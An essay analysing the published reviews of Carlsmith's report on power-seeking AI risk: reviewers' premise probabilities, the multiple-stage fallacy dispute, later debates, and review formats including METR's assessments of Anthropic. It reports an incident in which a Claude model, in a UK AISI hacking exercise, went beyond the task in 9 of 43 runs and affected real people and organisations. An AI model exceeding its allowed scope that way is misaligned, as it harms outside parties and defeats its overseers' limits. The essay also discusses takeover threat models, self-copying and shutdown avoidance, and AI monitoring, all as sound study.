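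Nanda and Levinstein were closer to Carlsmith. Nanda, at 9%, thought the discussion of deployment relied too much on rational cost-benefit analysis and neglected people's biases. He also wanted warning shots to be a separate variable. He gave Incentives only 50%. With Carlsmith's 80%, his total would have been about 14%. Levinstein, at 12%, wanted more on the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs, and on the possibility that people would hand over power voluntarily. Some of his other objections point towards a lower risk. He noted that humans aren't especially power-seeking and may have advantages over AI besides intelligence.

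### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also objected to how Carlsmith reached 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had named the multiple-stage fallacy years earlier. The mistake is in the probabilities people choose for each step, not in multiplying them. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain stay near 50% at each step, so *n* steps multiply to about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, close to their geometric mean, and worried that the multi-step format had produced it.

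He argued that the later probabilities should often be extreme. If the first premises of an argument are true, something is probably making them true, and it may make the others true as well. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. In a careless world each of three premises has a 90% chance, and in a careful world each has a 10% chance. Each premise has a 50% chance overall, so someone who ignores the connection between them would calculate a 12.5% chance that all three are true. The correct figure is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, about 36.5%. If the first premise is true, the world is probably careless, so the second has an 82% chance. If both are true, the third has an 89% chance.

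Carlsmith's report had an appendix that stated the argument positively, in terms of how humanity might survive. Soares was not reassured, because in that version people survive if any one of several things goes right. Moderate doubt about each of six such things drives the chance of survival to 63 in 64. He wanted Carlsmith to consider an argument in which survival needs several things to go right together, and gave this example:

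- Humanity has at least 20 years to prepare (50%).
- The technical problem of alignment is pretty easy (75%).
- Researchers take alignment seriously and handle it competently (60%).

The chance of all three is 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. He used them to argue that a person with moderate doubts can arrive at a low risk or a high one, depending on whether they list the requirements for disaster or for survival.

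Carlsmith found the example helpful but questioned whether humanity really needs all three. For instance, researchers who are only fairly competent might solve an easy problem. If people had a 30% chance of surviving without all three, the chance of survival would be 22.5% + 0.30 × 77.5%, or about 46%.

An AI catastrophe might happen without all six of Carlsmith's premises being true. The two main routes he considered were a world with weak incentives to build APS systems and a world where alignment is easy but developers get it wrong anyway. He did not think such routes accounted for anything close to half the risk. If he was right, adding them could at most double his 5%, but his probabilities for the six premises could still be too low.

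He replied to that worry that some arguments really are conjunctive, meaning that several separate things must all be true. For example, multiplying is clearly the right way to estimate the chance of winning the lottery and then being hit by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought the skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides and stating any hidden common cause as a separate premise. He believed the case for AI risk has at least three separate parts: AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it and die. General incompetence might link some of these, but he saw no obvious reason for the difficulty of alignment to depend on when AI arrives.

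Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and thought the case for survival was one of them. He also thought Carlsmith had not shown the skill needed to make his later probabilities extreme enough. If all six probabilities are equal, a reviewer has to put each premise as high as 89% to reach a total of 50%. Carlsmith's 5% corresponds to about 61% for each.

### The reviewers' own numbers

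Four reviewers supplied a second estimate or guess to compare with the product of their six premises.

| Reviewer | Product of six premises | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | A couple of percent (his guess in hindsight) |
| Lifland | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% (direct estimate) |
| Soares | 69% | 77% (product of three premises) |

Garfinkel's case is the most useful because he was not a pessimist and had no stake in showing that the method gives low answers, yet his own estimate of 0.4% surprised him. He said after publication that he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent, and that the many steps might have biased him downwards even if the argument really is conjunctive. Carlsmith was sympathetic to that possibility.

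Kokotajlo's gap is large, but he already believed in the fallacy and raised his direct estimate to 65% partly to correct for it, so that estimate can't also be evidence that the bias exists. To reach 65% with his 77% for Timelines, the other five premises would have to multiply to about 84%, but his own answers for them multiply to 57%.

Soares predicted that six premises would give him a lower total than three, then tried it and got 69%. He was choosing numbers quickly, in steps of five points. Raising two of his six answers by one step each, from 90% to 95% and from 95% to 100%, would bring the total back to 77%. Lifland's two figures match because he got his total by multiplying his six answers, so they aren't evidence for or against the charge.

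There is some sign that the six-question format lowers estimates, and it seems to have lowered Garfinkel's by a factor of about five. Good Judgment added a question about the fallacy to its 2023 survey, in which the superforecasters' median for the overall risk also exceeded the product of their medians for the six questions. But the format doesn't force a low estimate, since Soares got 69% from the same questions. Thorstad got 0.00002%, and no plausible correction for the format would make the two estimates agree.

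### The charge returns in 2025

The argument resumed on LessWrong in 2025 under the post *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, which recommended working for modest changes at AI companies, partly because the staff there know enough to notice bad arguments. Yudkowsky responded by asking how the "moderates" at Open Philanthropy had come to hold beliefs he considered absurd. One of his examples was Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which he attributed to the multiple-stage fallacy. He said the estimate included only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI.

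Another commenter pointed out that this was false. Carlsmith's 80% was the probability of strong incentives to build APS systems. People may try to build something without strong incentives, and an AI can be agentic without meeting the other conditions for an APS system. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

The commenter who corrected him still agreed that Carlsmith had committed the fallacy, because an AI takeover could easily happen without strong incentives to build APS systems specifically. This commenter would have given Incentives about 90%. Another participant thought even 90% was too low and offered to bet on it, suggesting a test of whether spending exceeded $1 billion a year. The first commenter explained that the remaining 10% was for other kinds of AI that might be more competitive by the time APS systems were possible, and on reflection moved closer to 95%. Someone else searched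 the report for a definition of "strong incentives" and found little guidance.

In the same thread, one participant objected to calling the report's faults obvious so long after the event, when hindsight makes many hard questions look easy. Another said the report was a poor example of what moderates believe. Yudkowsky repeated the general charge in December, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, where he called the report a "blatant" case of the fallacy.

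Raising Carlsmith's probability for Incentives from 80% to 95% would increase his total only from 5.1% to 6.1%. Even with Timelines and Incentives both at 100%, his other four probabilities would give a total of only about 10%.

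## What the reviews achieved and how they have held up

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for a probability at each step of the argument, which let readers see where any two of them disagreed. Kokotajlo and Garfinkel make a good test, because both took the argument seriously and still reached very different estimates.

| Premise | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Difficulty | 15% | 75% | 5.0 |
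| Disempowerment | 30% | 95% | 3.2 |
| Timelines | 30% | 77% | 2.6 |
| High-Impact Failures | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Catastrophe | 75% | 98% | 1.3 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Product of all six | 0.4% | 44% | 107 |

Garfinkel and Kokotajlo differed most on Alignment Difficulty, but adopting Kokotajlo's 75% there alone would have raised Garfinkel's total only to 2%. Adopting Kokotajlo's figure for Disempowerment as well would have raised it to 6.4%. Kokotajlo gave every premise a higher probability, and the small differences on High-Impact Failures, Catastrophe and Incentives together contribute about as much to the gap as the difference on Timelines. Multiplying the probabilities may also explain some of the gap, since Kokotajlo's direct estimate of 65% is only about 30 times the couple of percent that Garfinkel would have guessed.

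Comparing the numbers can also reveal a disagreement that a reviewer plays down. Aschenbrenner named correction and catastrophe as his main objections, but he differed most from Carlsmith on Timelines, where Carlsmith's figure was 2.6 times his, compared with 2 times for Disempowerment and 1.9 times for Catastrophe.

Readers have to go to the written replies for the reasons behind a number such as 20% for Disempowerment. In his exchange with Aschenbrenner, published by Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thought the two of them disagreed mainly about how far people without aligned APS systems could get with narrower AI tools, better cybersecurity and control of computer chips. Aschenbrenner said he could change his mind in response to technical research on whether many AI systems might deceive people in the same way at once, and on whether AI abilities might suddenly take off.

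Some exchanges cleared up plain misreadings. Carlsmith at first thought Kokotajlo's argument about computing power meant that every tenfold increase must be equally likely to produce APS systems. After Kokotajlo drew some graphs to explain, Carlsmith accepted something close to Kokotajlo's claim for anyone who starts out 80% confident that a trillionfold increase would be enough, though he did not start there himself.

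### Anchoring and unclear premises

Reviewers had seen Carlsmith's probabilities before giving their own, but one estimate made without looking at his is available for comparison. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he entered his own numbers this way and got 3%. He then decided that he had set the probability of High-Impact Failures too low and that 4% was more accurate. So a reader can arrive near Carlsmith's 5% without copying it. But Shah is one person, and he may not be fully independent, since Carlsmith thanks him in the report for input on earlier stages of the project.

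Shah also used Carlsmith's six steps, so hiding the numbers would not have removed any bias in the steps. Lifland (2022), in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, warned that the framing might bias Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers alike towards low estimates. If he was right, agreement among people who used the same steps is weak evidence that the steps are reliable. Open Philanthropy could have asked reviewers for an overall probability before sending them the report, and again at the end.

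Garfinkel's trouble with Disempowerment went beyond the $1 trillion threshold. He told Open Philanthropy that he found it hard to give the report's central claim a probability because he couldn't picture the world it described. He thought AI systems killing or imprisoning everyone would obviously count as disempowerment, but he was unsure about the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which computer emulations of human brains come to run the economy. Carlsmith answered that it depends on whether the emulations count as human and on how far people intended the change. He granted that an intermediate case is awkward, where people hand over power through a long series of voluntary trades although most of them wouldn't have wanted the result on reflection. He also counted as disempowerment worlds where humans aren't persecuted but have few resources to pursue their own ends.

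This matters for the comparison with Kokotajlo because a ratio of 3.2 on Disempowerment could reflect different forecasts, different ideas of what counts as disempowerment, or both. The second anonymous reviewer's ambiguous answer on Timelines is a simpler failure that one email would probably have resolved.

Garfinkel's review is also limited evidence of how a newcomer would react to the report, because he had read earlier drafts and talked to Carlsmith. He said he would otherwise have changed his views more. The discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned influenced him most.

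### What changed afterwards

Open Philanthropy told the reviewers that their answers would help improve the next version of the report, but there is little sign that they did. Carlsmith kept the six premises, their original probabilities and the three-part definition of an APS system that Garfinkel had wanted to simplify. His revision of August 2024 only repaired or added links and corrected a typo. The acknowledgements name only two of the published reviewers, Garfinkel and Soares. Carlsmith made his concessions in the margins of the reviews, so people who read only the report will miss them.

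Carlsmith also wrote a condensed version of the report for *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection that Oxford University Press published in September 2025. On his page for *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, he describes it only as a shorter version of the report, which is no evidence that the reviews shaped it.

His move to more than 10% is harder to interpret. He announced it in a note in May 2022, five months after posting the reviews, and gave no reason. Moving towards the typical reviewer would have lowered his estimate, because the median of the ten reviews he had by then was 2%. The pessimistic reviewers may have persuaded him, since he had told Soares that he might revise his figure for Disempowerment and had told Garfinkel that the format might bias estimates downwards. Or he may have been reacting to a year of progress in AI. The change may also be smaller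 than it looks, because Carlsmith wrote in the report that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

Carlsmith didn't give new figures for the six premises when he raised his overall estimate above 10% in 2022. Doubling Alignment Difficulty to 80% would be enough to produce that increase, and so would smaller increases to several premises. Readers can therefore tell much more precisely where he disagreed with Kokotajlo in 2021 than where his own views changed over the following year.

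### The premises in late 2026

Five years of AI progress have made the low answers for Timelines look less plausible. Wallace gave a 10% chance that APS systems would become feasible by 2070, Aschenbrenner 25% and Garfinkel 30%. MirrorCode, a test from the research groups METR and Epoch AI, requires AI agents to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Current agents can complete such tasks that would take people weeks, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report*. With 44 years left until 2070, 10% now looks far too low, even though programming is only one field and an APS system must also understand what power over people would achieve.

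If all three reviewers had put Timelines at 95% and kept their other answers, Wallace's total would be about 16%, Aschenbrenner's 2% and Garfinkel's 1.3%. Wallace's total would rise from well below Carlsmith's original 5% to well above it. The other two would stay below 5% because most of their optimism was about what happens after APS systems arrive. Wallace might not have kept his other answers, though, because he saw building APS systems and understanding their goals as closely connected.

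Thorstad's 20% for Incentives has also aged badly, and the 50% given by Nanda and both anonymous reviewers looks low. AI companies now use their own models to speed up AI research. Anthropic treats this as a separate risk, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. This is good evidence of strong incentives to build systems that plan. It is less clear that the incentives to build systems with strategic awareness are equally strong, since an agent might write software for weeks without considering what it could gain from controlling people.

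There is some evidence on Alignment Difficulty, all of it small-scale. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, as described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

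These failures show that a leading developer had not trained its model to stay within bounds. Carlsmith's premise depends on the model seeking power and on the behaviour being hard to train away, and the failures show neither. The incident does support an objection from a reader of the published reviews, who noticed that the argument relies heavily on somebody deciding to deploy a dangerous system. The reader pointed out that programmers run software hundreds of times before they deploy it, so the harm may be done before deployment.

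The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests. Carlsmith's report had predicted this sort of correction on a much larger scale, with increasingly severe failures followed by product recalls, regulation and perhaps international agreements. Soares would probably answer that changing a test's settings requires almost no sacrifice, whereas he had doubted that governments would give up something valuable.

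Nobody has yet seen power-seeking AI do anything close to $1 trillion of damage, so the premises High-Impact Failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe remain untested. These are the premises on which the superforecasters were far more optimistic than Carlsmith. Faster AI progress makes it more urgent to examine their doubts, but does not show that they were wrong.

### Did the 5% steer the money?

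Besides objecting to the report's arithmetic, Yudkowsky charged in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025) that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement around it had let bad estimates control funding and had promoted them at the expense of better ones. He named Carlsmith's report and a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, with a median date about 30 years away. He recalled staff telling him in person that the two reports represented Open Philanthropy's view, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should expect decisions about its grants to rest on roughly those premises.

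He asked insiders to correct him with evidence that, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people who expected AI sooner or put the chance of ruin at 10% or more had real power over substantial grants, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. It would not impress him that Open Philanthropy discussed other opinions or invited dissenters to speak.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had disagreed with parts of both reports at the time, remembered them as earnest attempts to find out what was true and open the reasoning to criticism. He agreed that the authors' jobs at a big funder complicated matters, but thought it was more important that somebody was advancing the discussion. Yudkowsky accepted that the authors were earnest, but thought they had failed to keep their beliefs from drifting towards what suited their funders and friends, and had not realised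 how hard this was.

Other replies were about what people had believed. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord had asked well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, to estimate independently when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The middle of their eight median dates was 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, added that close advisers to Open Philanthropy had expected AI within 10 to 20 years, and that people around the funder generally expected it sooner than Cotra forecast in her report. A commenter called titotal objected to calling any of these forecasts bad when neither general AI nor a catastrophe had happened yet. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra was forecasting AI that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, and he still thought a date around 2050 was reasonable for that.

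Ord's figures are a good answer to the claim that Oxford as a whole expected AI late. But Yudkowsky had asked about grants, and none of these replies identifies one. His own evidence about grants is a remembered conversation. Open Philanthropy did run its research programme to help decide how to divide its money, so it would be surprising if the reports had no influence, but establishing how much they had would require its grant records.

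Soares's review is limited evidence in this dispute. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he called the report clear and well-reasoned but its estimate "much too low". Open Philanthropy had sought out such criticism, and Carlsmith linked to the review from his own post almost a year before ChatGPT, so the funder did not hide the pessimists' case. But Yudkowsky had already conceded that Open Philanthropy tolerated dissent, and publishing a review does not change where grants go. Carlsmith also raised his own estimate above 10% before ChatGPT. That counts against the charge at least as much as the review does, though it doesn't show who controlled the grants either.

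### Two other ways to run a review

Carlsmith's reviewers mostly responded to his report individually. The Forecasting Research Institute instead brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. Its paper *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes eight weeks of discussion in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts in the field, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

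The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, which were questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change people's minds about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

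One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. The participants did find that they agreed on some forecasts, with both groups giving about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

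Carlsmith's form could not have revealed this, because every question in it stops at 2070. Most of the institute's questions will have answers by 2030, which will also show who was right about the near future. Both projects involved a great deal of careful argument but seem to have changed people's views very little.

Unlike the reviews of Carlsmith's report, METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic were meant to check a company's claims against evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out a case in numbered claims, as Carlsmith did, but grades them in words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", the kind of wording that Open Philanthropy had asked its reviewers to avoid. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version and described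 their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. Examples missing from the public version gave them a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than outsiders would have.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. METR later saw much more for a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research, but it could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that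 Anthropic had made cuts, so readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust. Carlsmith's whole argument was already public, so his readers had to take almost nothing on trust.

Carlsmith's reviewers could not stop him from publishing or make him revise, whereas a journal editor can use reviews to reject a paper or hold it back until the author deals with the objections. His draft had been public for more than three months when Aschenbrenner dated his review, and Carlsmith could concede a point in the margin without changing the report. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants had no paper to accept or reject. In METR's October review, the company under review had the power to block publication.
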